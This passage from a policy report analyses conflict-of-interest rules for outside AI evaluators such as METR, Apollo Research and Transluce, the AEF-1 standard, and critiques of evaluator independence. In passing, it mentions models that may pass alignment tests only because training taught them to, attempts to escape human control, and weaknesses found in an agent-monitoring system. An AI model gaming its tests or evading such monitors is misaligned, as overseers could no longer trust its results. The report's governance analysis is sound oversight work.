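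Financial conflicts are easier to remove than personal ones. An evaluator paid from a common pool could still have a friend at the developer, and one assigned at random could still be a former colleague of its staff. Only recusal would address these ties, and none of the experiments here tested it. The Gujarat auditors also spent only about three days a year at each factory, whereas an embedded evaluator may spend months with the same team.

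Back-checks could catch errors from any kind of tie, because they test the result rather than the person. They worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet within a couple of weeks. A second team might be able to check a benchmark score in a similar way, but a judgement about whether a model is likely to deceive its developers is much harder to repeat. Random assignment also requires enough qualified people without ties, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial.

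## What the written rules for AI evaluators require

AI evaluators have mostly written their own safeguards, whereas a court wrote those for environmental auditors in Gujarat. The AI Evaluator Forum issued its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's staff helped write the standard, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Transluce, METR and Apollo Research also have their own conflict policies. The rules are firmest on shares and current jobs, and much vaguer about former colleagues and co-authors, the kind of tie that the journal studies measured.

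### The four texts

AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and covers access and transparency as well as independence. Three of its sections deal with conflicts of interest:

- Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", in the wording that Bak-Coleman quotes.
- Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish a conflict policy and put it into practice.
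- Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".

A checklist turns the last requirement into specific questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or its direct competitors. Section 2.4 requires disclosure, so whether anyone steps aside depends largely on the policy each evaluator writes under section 2.3. The AI Evaluator Forum counts evaluations or principles from Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early uses of the standard.

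METR's test is whether a tie would give an outsider materially less trust in an assessment. It doesn't list which ties count or set a time limit, so it could cover an old friendship as well as shares. Staff must also record how people with a potential conflict contributed, so a lead author might fail the test while someone with the same tie who only checked a few charts passes.

The weak point is that METR's own staff have to judge what would worry an outsider. Almost everyone in their field knows someone at a developer, so they may overlook things that would worry a stranger. METR also promises to publish only the conflicts it has not mitigated. If it moves someone to another project, readers may never hear of it, just as journals don't report recusals.

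Apollo Research published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* in November 2025, eight days before AEF-1 came out. The document's only rule about individual staff is that Apollo recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating it. The norms set no minimum amount, so one share might be enough, and they don't specify who decides whether someone has an interest. Apollo describes them as some details of an internal policy, so the full version may be more precise. But an outsider can't cite an unpublished rule in a complaint, and Eisner and colleagues got far more corrections from journals with a published policy than from journals without one.

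Transluce has published the most detailed rules of any evaluator, last updated on 3 November 2026. Staff, board members and some contractors must report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation intended to provide public accountability or trust. Transluce can then recuse them or subject their work to extra scrutiny. At a minimum, it recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant.

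Some of Transluce's wording is loose. The duty to report covers people who oversee an evaluation, but compulsory recusal covers only those "carrying out" the work. A board member with shares in OpenAI would have to report them, but the compulsory recusal rule would not clearly stop that person from overseeing an evaluation of OpenAI's models. The policy also doesn't define a "significant" financial interest. It defines "direct equity" but doesn't use the term anywhere else, perhaps because it is left over from an earlier draft.

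| Text | Ties covered | Lookback window | Response | Who decides | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | potential conflicts; the checklist asks about current jobs | none in the employment question | disclosure | the evaluator | potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |
| METR | any tie that would materially reduce an outsider's trust | none in the trust test | mitigation where possible, otherwise disclosure | METR | unmitigated conflicts |
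| Apollo's summary | financial interest in the organisation under evaluation | none | recusal | not specified | no commitment to disclose staff ties |
| Transluce | potential conflicts, with a stricter rule for current jobs and significant financial interests | none | private reporting, then recusal or extra scrutiny; recusal is compulsory under the stricter rule | Transluce | information relevant to potential conflicts, alongside the results |

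In all four cases, the evaluator judges its own staff. Neither Transluce's policy nor Apollo's summary describes any procedure for checking what staff declare, or any penalty for leaving something out. Most journal policies don't describe these either.

### A recent co-author under each rule

None of these provisions mentions recent collaborators. Suppose again that an evaluator wrote a paper with OpenAI's researchers fourteen months ago and is now due to assess OpenAI's training. A PNAS editor with the same tie to an author would have to pass the manuscript to another editor. Under Apollo's summary, the evaluator would stay on the project, because a joint paper is not a financial interest. Transluce would have to decide whether the paper was a potential conflict and, if so, whether extra scrutiny was enough. METR's decision would depend on the evaluator's role and how much METR thought an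 outsider would mind.

The table applies the more specific rules to this person and four others. It leaves out METR, whose test gives no fixed answers.

| Evaluator's tie to the developer | Answer to AEF-1's employment question | Apollo's summary | Transluce's compulsory recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a joint paper 14 months ago | no | may take part | does not apply |
| Left its staff six months ago and kept no shares | no | may take part | does not apply |
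| Is discussing a job there | no | unclear | unclear |
| Owns $50,000 of its shares | no | must step aside | probably applies |
| Works there part-time | yes | probably must step aside | applies |

Talks about a job are a hard case because a possible salary could count as a financial interest, but many people would not think of it as one until they had a written offer, and by then the evaluation might be over. Asking evaluators directly about such talks would remove the ambiguity.

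Liu and colleagues graded publishers' rules by whether an editor must, should or may step aside. Apollo's rule on financial interests and Transluce's rule on current jobs and significant financial interests belong in the strictest tier, with PNAS. For all other ties, Transluce is in the lowest tier, with PLOS, because recusal is only one of its options. METR is in the lowest tier for every tie, although its promise to disclose unmitigated conflicts gives readers more information than any of the six publishers did. AEF-1 is harder to place because its firm ban on control by the developer applies to organisations, and a duty to disclose a personal tie doesn't by itself require anyone to step aside.

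PNAS's 2011 ban on recent collaborators as editors is the only change of its kind after which researchers found a measurable fall in ties. The rules that AI evaluators publish do not yet include an equivalent. If the journal results carry over, these rules are unlikely to do much about co-authors, even if they are strict and effective for shareholders.

A form can ask about joint papers without making co-authorship grounds for compulsory recusal. Answering takes a few minutes, and the evaluator can still decide to keep the person on. There is an argument against compulsory recusal, because evaluators need people who understand how developers train their models, and many of those people learned it by working with developers. A ban on everyone with a joint paper from the past four years might remove the best-qualified assessors while keeping someone whose closest friend works at the company.

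### Who pays the evaluator

The three organisations have very different ideas about money, although all of them want to protect their independence.

| Source of support | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | has accepted none | generally asks for market rates | allowed, but had done no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026 |
| Grants from developers | has accepted none | refuses them from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | allowed with disclosure; received none in 2025 |
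| Donations from developers' employees | refuses them from employees of frontier companies | not covered in its summary | allowed; 38% of revenue in 2025 |
| Free use of models or computing | accepts free tokens | not covered in its summary | allowed; disclosed in the research that uses it |

Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger and older industries, and asks clients for "fair market value" until the field develops better arrangements. It won't take miscellaneous grants or investments from clients outside their contracts, which prevents clients from disguising rewards in those forms. It also refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome.

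That last rule deals with the crudest incentive, a bonus for a favourable report, though a report paid for that way would have little credibility anyway. But a fixed fee also gives an evaluator a reason to please the client if the client chooses who gets the next contract, as factories did in Gujarat. To judge how strong this incentive is, a reader would need to know how much of Apollo's revenue comes from each developer, and the published norms don't commit Apollo to releasing those figures.

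METR avoids fees altogether and relies on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office, which supervises the same developers. METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier companies also covers gifts made at their direction. It is unclear from the public statement whether the ban applies when such an employee gives to a pooled fund whose managers then choose to support METR.

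Refusing this money makes it harder for METR to fund its work. In its 2025 progress report, METR appealed for donations and estimated that each of its three main programmes could make good use of around $5 million in 2026. It also still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. METR does not state the value of the free tokens it receives (tokens are the units of text that models process and companies bill for).

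Transluce's policy allows it to accept money from AI developers and their employees, but it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them each year. In 2025, 32% came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These figures include no money from the companies themselves. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers and refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control.

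Transluce's disclosure of these percentages is unusually candid, and METR's and Apollo's published terms include no comparable figure. But Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. Someone who left Anthropic in January with very valuable stock in the company and donated in February would not add to the 32%, and neither would an outside investor in Anthropic. The percentage of donations from everyone who gains when Anthropic does well could therefore be higher.

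None of these arrangements resembles the common pool that paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes something closer to it. Frontier companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help set up. The article calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a large system of assessment. A common fund could make an evaluator's income less dependent on a particular developer, but it would achieve less if developers still chose their evaluators.

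### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

The most detailed criticism of AEF-1's wording comes from Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research. In a post on 28 November 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's members were too closely linked to AI companies through donors and career moves for the public to see them as independent. People involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then criticised the standard itself in a second post on 3 December, calling it "Swiss cheese".

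The second post opens with a hypothetical case in which a man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluation organisation. During an evaluation of the company, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace the shares he gave up. He also worries that the company would not invite him back after an unfavourable report. Bak-Coleman argues that the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would catch none of these conflicts.

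The strongest criticism is of the employment question. Because of the word "simultaneously", an evaluator who left the developer last week, has just finished a consulting contract or is waiting for a job offer can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that every conflict policy he has read accounts for recency in some way. Like AEF-1, Apollo's norms and Transluce's policy have no lookback window.

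The Forum could answer that section 2.4 already requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, whether or not the checklist asks about them. A pending job offer is plainly a potential conflict, so the man in the invented case would breach the standard, read this way, if he kept quiet. But Baethge's study of a German medical journal suggests that a general duty to disclose is a poor substitute for a direct question. An evaluator who has truthfully answered no to a question about employment may also feel that they have nothing more to disclose about it.

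Bak-Coleman reads section 2.2 correctly on competitors. The section bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not bar a rival from doing so. An organisation that OpenAI controlled could therefore assess Anthropic without breaching that section, although section 2.4 would require it to disclose any equity stake that OpenAI held. Such an evaluator would have a reason to be harsh, which could mislead readers as badly as leniency would. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant to their guidelines. A panel member with that tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects.

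The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter is stricter. Its condition against ownership or governance by frontier companies covers rivals as well as the company under assessment. This would rule out the OpenAI example, but the letter is a call to companies, and the standard evaluators report against is AEF-1. The letter also leaves unclear whether the condition covers a minority stake, which gives an investor a financial interest but not necessarily control.

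Bak-Coleman also accuses AEF-1 of having "a soft spot for family, friends, and colleagues". The standard covers direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. A sister is none of these, so the specific provision doesn't cover her shares in the invented case. Transluce's recusal rule covers the same relatives. There are practical reasons for a short list, since staff may not know what their siblings own and can't force them to reveal it. Those reasons don't apply to colleagues, because people know whom they have worked with and much of the evidence is already in public records.

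Developers control future access, so an evaluator may soften a report in order to be invited back. Better wording in the rules could only partly fix this incentive. Disclosure would not remove it, and it applies even to an organisation that takes no money. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum called for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, but did not explicitly ask companies to guarantee access for the next evaluation.

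The other objection is that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR and Transluce partly address this in their own policies. METR refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, and Transluce reports the share it receives from them. Neither published rule covers former employees or outside investors. The Forum could require evaluators to ask their largest donors about such holdings, though some donors would probably refuse to answer, and a small evaluator might not be able to afford to turn them away.

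Some of the criticism is less convincing. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1's 19 pages with the roughly one-page conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, but AEF-1 also sets terms for access and transparency, so their lengths aren't comparable. The complaint about AEF-1's sources is fairer. By Bak-Coleman's count, nearly all of its 39 references are specific to AI and about a third are self-citations, although medicine and publishing have decades of experience with conflict rules. The post also calls the evaluations "clearly captured", meaning that the industry already controls them. Gaps in a standard make such control easier to hide, but they don't establish that it exists.

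### What governments ask of evaluators

Official rules have so far focused on making developers bring in outside evaluators. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this step if the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. Evaluators qualify if they have expertise and good information security and promise to keep commercial secrets.

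A former colleague of the developer's safety team could easily meet all three of those conditions, but they don't establish that the person is independent. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' independence. The European Commission's report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers both qualifications and independence. Evaluators also contribute to this work. METR (2025) published a framework document linked to the code, with a section on independent external assessors, and is under contract to advise the AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

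California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. This tells the public that an outsider was involved, but not whether the outsider used to work for the company. Johnson (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits, but lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

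The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives an overview of the many proposals in state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. The Center is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, so it has a stake in how governments treat evaluators.

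Avani Desai criticised a White House agreement on AI in November 2026 and, in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and *Fortune* disclosed this at the top of the article, before the argument. Most journals do less to disclose an editor's ties.

Governments are also working on common methods. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The document's introduction describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI and gives the network's purpose as building internationally recognised ways to measure advanced systems.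 Shared methods would make it easier for a second team to repeat an evaluation and catch a biased result, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency about evaluations, according to a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Canadian institute wants evaluators to state their intent and methods clearly but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as datasets on biological weapons or successful ways around safeguards. A list of the evaluators' past employers and co-authors wouldn't help anyone do that. Privacy is a better reason to withhold some information about evaluators, especially about their discussions of possible jobs and their family finances, but joint papers are already public.

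## Ties declared and acted on in published AI evaluations

Evaluators' past jobs and joint projects are often easy to find, and critics have begun to compare them with the evaluators' reports. In the December 2026 post on AEF-1, Bak-Coleman gave four examples in which a stricter standard would have required someone to disclose a tie or step aside. METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 is a fifth case, in which METR itself published the terms of the work.

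| Evaluation | Tie | Where readers could learn of it | Question that would have covered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic | apparently in the assessment's own disclosures | Is anyone discussing a job with the developer? |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | a contributor had come from OpenAI | the contributor's website | Has anyone worked there recently? |
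| Transluce on OpenAI's model GPT-4o | a co-author had consulted for OpenAI | the co-author's website and OpenAI's list of contributors | Has anyone consulted for the developer? |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic had invested in Goodfire | Goodfire's announcement of the investment | AEF-1 already covers a competitor's stake |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic gave METR access and could edit its draft | a note at the top of the summary | The note covers this tie, but not those of individual staff |

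Bak-Coleman mentions no recusal or other safeguard in the first four cases. There may have been some, since an evaluator can limit a person's role without telling the public.

### Job talks during an assessment

METR's November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, because discussing a job is not employment. Bak-Coleman links to the transparency disclosures in METR's own assessment as evidence of the talks, so METR seems to have told readers about the tie even though the question did not require it.

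This tie counts towards the declaration rate, but it is unclear whether it counts towards the action rate. METR might have kept the evaluator away from the most sensitive judgements, asked a colleague to check the work or changed nothing. Under its policy, METR has to publish a conflict only if it has not mitigated it, so the disclosure may mean the evaluator kept a full role, but METR could also have published more than the policy requires.

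If the evaluator was one of the six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal tools, recusal would have removed a sixth of that team, and METR would have needed Anthropic's agreement to bring in a replacement quickly.

Readers could do little to check the evaluator's judgement because Anthropic had redacted evidence, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Hoping for a job at Anthropic could influence such a judgement without the evaluator noticing. An evaluator could not count on toughness towards Anthropic improving their chances of being hired, although it might.

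A better question would help only if METR asked it again before signing the report, because job talks can begin after an evaluator moves into the developer's office.

### Past work for OpenAI

The second case is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. Bak-Coleman points out that one person credited under "Evaluations and infrastructure" had left OpenAI to join METR, and that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. The source for the move is a page on that person's website, dated September 2025, eight months before the report.

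METR obviously knew where its employee had worked, but the tie was missing from the checklist. A researcher who counted private declarations would therefore classify it differently from one who counted only public ones. Its effect on the report is hard to guess. Someone who builds the software that runs the tests usually has less influence on the conclusions than a lead author, and METR's policy takes account of such differences. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues or have left on bad terms. Shares in OpenAI would be a more serious problem, but Bak-Coleman does not allege that this person kept any.

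A co-author of Transluce's *Mental Health Behavior Report*, which evaluated GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion. OpenAI also lists this person as a contributor to the same model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. A contributor might hesitate to report a serious problem that the card had missed. But the consulting was about a different risk, and it may have made the co-author a better judge of the model.

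The co-author's website and OpenAI's system card both mention the consulting, but a reader of the evaluation would have to know to look there. Bak-Coleman does not say whether Transluce's report mentions it. Transluce's current policy would not require recusal, because the consulting had ended. If the co-author was an outside collaborator, the policy might not require them to disclose the consulting privately either, because that duty covers only some contractors.

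PNAS's 48-month window would probably cover both people's work for OpenAI. With the same window, both ties would therefore have appeared on the form, but METR and Transluce could still have decided that neither was serious enough for recusal.

### A rival's investment in Goodfire

Goodfire has a company-wide tie to Anthropic, which invested in it in April 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

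Personal recusal cannot deal with this kind of tie, because every Goodfire employee works for a company that Anthropic invested in. Goodfire could decline the assignment, or Anthropic could sell its stake. OpenAI could also limit what Goodfire sees and ask another organisation to replicate its most important findings.

OpenAI presumably knew about Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, since Goodfire had announced it. OpenAI may not have worried much about unfairly harsh findings, because Goodfire's main task was to help its researchers monitor and debug training. It had more reason to worry that details of its training methods would reach a competitor. Confidentiality terms can address that risk, but they would not affect any bias in Goodfire's findings. It is not public whether OpenAI imposed such terms because of Anthropic's stake.

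### The terms that METR publishes

METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 starts with a "Note on independence", which covers the unpaid agreement, Anthropic's chance to edit the draft and METR's approval of the final text. Three weeks later, METR (2026) used the same note for Claude Opus 5.5, changing only the model's name and the link. METR (2026) used the note again in its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2.

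The note covers money and control over the text, which affect METR as a whole, but contains nothing about the people who did the work. A standard paragraph works for terms that stay the same from one project to the next, but METR would have to write a new disclosure each time to cover its evaluators' friendships, past jobs and joint papers.

METR has also published the terms of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low. METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report separately. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the risk that models would act against their developers' intentions. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covered the risk from AI that does AI research. Anthropic's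 rights over the text varied between projects.

| What METR assessed | Anthropic's rights | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off on the final text |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report | veto publication or redact any part | no redactions and no changed conclusions |
| Automated research section of the same report | redact non-public information | METR described all redactions important to its conclusions |
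| AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

A veto is the hardest of these rights for readers to account for, because a vetoed review leaves them nothing to assess. Jurkovic and colleagues stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that its feedback had led only to minor changes. They expected different terms for later work. In the two November publications, METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

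These statements at least show that Anthropic had a say in the text, and roughly how much it used that power. They also suggest that METR will publish awkward facts about its own position when it has a regular place for them.

### The case that METR is too close to Anthropic

Four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and gave METR as an example, Gyges (2026) argued flatly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. The first and most serious objection was that METR is not independent. As evidence, Gyges cited METR's own statements that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some AI companies' staff.

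Gyges praised METR's candour but thought the statement understated the problem. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest, and that the managers who control the accountant's career should have no such history with the client's managers either. By that standard, METR would probably have to recuse itself as an organisation. Gyges suggested that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

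Gyges had three other objections:

- METR is too small. It had about 35 employees, not all of whom worked on evaluations, while Anthropic employed thousands.
- METR accepts free tokens from AI companies, and some of its funding has indirect links to Anthropic's investors.
- METR has no legal power. A bank supervisor works for the government, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

METR's statement supports only part of Gyges's first objection. It refers to AI companies in general, so it is evidence of closeness to the industry but not to Anthropic in particular. It also doesn't show that any METR evaluator has lived with or dated an Anthropic employee, or that the staff with strong ties worked on Anthropic's models.

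But METR's wording is also too vague to rebut the charge. "Some staff" could mean three people or thirty, and may or may not include the lead author of an assessment. Researchers cannot calculate a declaration rate from it either, because it does not give the number of ties. METR could say more without naming anyone, for example that two of six evaluators on a project had close friends at the company. None of the rules published by METR, Apollo or Transluce gives an outsider the job of judging staff conflicts. An outside review of the kind Gyges proposes would address that weakness too.

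The objection about size is more about capacity than conflicts, since a small evaluator can be independent and still miss things. Being small does make recusal harder, because fewer people can take over the work. But METR already had the means to grow. In August 2026, a month before Gyges's essay, it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

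Nine days after Gyges, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them.

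Cotra in effect concedes that METR can't yet do for an AI company what an accountant does for a bank, though the essay is not a reply to Gyges and does not discuss friendships. The essay also makes personal ties look more worrying, because an accountant with a friend at the client still has to apply detailed rules that another accountant can check, whereas an AI evaluator without such rules has to rely more on judgement.

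### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's reviews are the best evidence that it is not too close to Anthropic to criticise the company. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026).

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also faulted the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could take over completely.

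METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including results from its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. METR published both its original review, which it recommended to readers, and a second version that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make. Each version has an appendix that explains the differences. Outsiders can see what changed after METR and Anthropic discussed the report, which they can't do with the pre-release summaries.

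METR also criticised the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In the review of automated research, METR agreed that July's models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

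The two organisations also differed over how to describe how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the public and private versions of the August report. In public, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a factor of two. In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

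An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish any of this. But in all three reviews METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk was low. That conclusion may have been right, and in May METR gave independent reasons for accepting it. The reviews show that METR will publish criticism of a survey, but they did not test whether it would publish a finding that one of Anthropic's models is too dangerous to use, which would harm Anthropic much more.

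METR has also examined OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new ones, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in March. Doing similar work at both companies makes it less likely that METR favours Anthropic, but it doesn't address the concern that METR is too close to AI companies in general.

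### Why the cases don't give a rate

Only one of the four ties on Bak-Coleman's list seems to have been disclosed alongside the evaluation. This doesn't establish a declaration rate of 25%, because Bak-Coleman was looking for gaps in AEF-1 and chose cases that illustrated them. A list compiled by METR's supporters might contain only ties that METR had declared in full, and would be equally useless as a sample.

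Counting the criticisms against each organisation could also make the most candid one look the most conflicted. Outsiders can find an old job on a personal website, but they usually learn about job talks or friendships only if the evaluator reveals them. METR itself seems to have supplied the evidence for the job-talks case, and Gyges's main evidence was METR's own statement about social ties.

Successful recusals would not appear in published evaluations, just as they do not appear in journals. If METR had learned of the job talks before the assessment began and moved that person to a project on another company, the assessment would have had no tie to disclose, and Bak-Coleman would have had one fewer example. The cases therefore come disproportionately from people who stayed on their assessments.

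The cases also cannot show whether AEF-1 changed anyone's behaviour. METR lists one review of an Anthropic risk report from before the standard came out in December 2025 and four from afterwards, so even a complete record of staff ties would include only one earlier review for comparison. The work also changed in October 2026, when Anthropic gave METR's staff far more access. If METR declared more ties after that, the reason might be the standard, closer contact with Anthropic's employees or attention from critics.

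## What a small pool and commercial ties change

If METR had taken the evaluator with a possible job at Anthropic off the assessment, another expert would have had to do the work. A journal with a large editorial board can usually find a replacement, but an AI evaluation organisation may have only a few people who understand how a developer trains its models. Some ties, such as a donor's shares in the developer, affect all of them.

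### What recusal costs in expertise

The people who know most about a paper's subject are also the most likely to have worked with its authors. Liu and colleagues measured this with a graph-embedding model, which places papers and scientists with similar research close together in a mathematical space. Among the 5% of papers that best matched their editor's expertise, about 17% had an editor with a tie to an author, three times the share among all papers.

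Just over 70% of the papers whose editor had a tie could have gone to a better-matched editor on the same board who had none. For the rest, recusal would have meant a less suitable editor.

A narrower rule would send slightly fewer papers to less suitable editors. If editors had to step aside only when the earlier team had 20 or fewer co-authors, 25.5% of the papers would still go to a less suitable editor, and with a limit of ten, 21% would. These percentages include even slight losses of expertise, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the replacements would have made worse decisions.

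At PNAS, the average match between editors and papers did not measurably worsen after the 2011 ban, but the average could hide some worse matches. Liu and colleagues estimate that the ban had moved about 6.4% of papers to other editors after four years. If 30% of those papers went to someone less suitable, that would be only about 2% of all papers, and better matches for some of the others could cancel out the loss.

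When every suitable board member has ties, many publishers let the journal invite a guest editor. Liu and colleagues warn that this takes time and adds to the board's work. Journals can also employ professional editors, as *Nature* and *Science* do. These editors give up academic publishing, so they have fewer ties of this kind, but not every publisher can afford them.

### How many people an evaluator needs

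Suppose an evaluator has n people qualified to carry out an assessment, and each has a tie to the developer with probability c. If the ties are independent of each other, the chance that everyone has one is cⁿ, so:

probability that at least one person is free = 1 − cⁿ

| Qualified people | c = 17% | c = 50% | c = 80% | c = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.5% | 88% | 49% | 14% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% | 46% |
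| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92% |

The 17% column uses the rate for the journals' best-matched editors, which is only a rough guide to how many potential editors have ties because it leaves out those who stepped aside. At that rate, a journal with three candidates would nearly always find an editor without ties. At 80%, an evaluator with three candidates would find no one without ties about half the time.

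Nobody has measured c for AI evaluators, and it depends on what the rule counts as a conflict as well as on who the staff are. An evaluator that counted only joint papers from the past two years might find that a fifth of its staff had ties to a developer. Adding past jobs, friendships and discussions about future jobs could raise the share to four-fifths. A broader rule catches more conflicts but leaves fewer people to replace those who are recused.

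An embedded assessment also needs more than one person. METR's team at Anthropic has six members. If an evaluator had 20 qualified people and c was 80%, it would have a 99% chance of finding at least one person without ties, but only about a 20% chance of finding six. If it couldn't find six, it would have to choose between a smaller team and one that included people with ties.

### Shared funders and former employers

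These figures are too optimistic because ties in a small field aren't independent. People who worked in the same OpenAI department all have a tie to OpenAI, and one donor who holds shares in Anthropic may support several evaluators.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a shared donor or former employer gives every candidate a tie to the developer. If that doesn't happen, each candidate still has a 60% chance of having a tie of their own. The overall chance for each person is 80%, as before (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), but the formula becomes:

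probability that at least one person is free = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)

With three candidates, the probability falls from 49% to 39%. With 50, it falls from almost 100% to 50%, and recruiting more people from the same circle can't raise it further. To raise it, an evaluator would have to recruit people whose careers and funding have no connection to the shared source.

Bak-Coleman gives examples of how closely the evaluators are connected. Rajiv Dattani, a board member of METR and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, another member of the AI Evaluator Forum, had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making charity. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the Forum's twelve members grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors are an important source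 of AI safety funding. The Center for Democracy and Technology is an exception.

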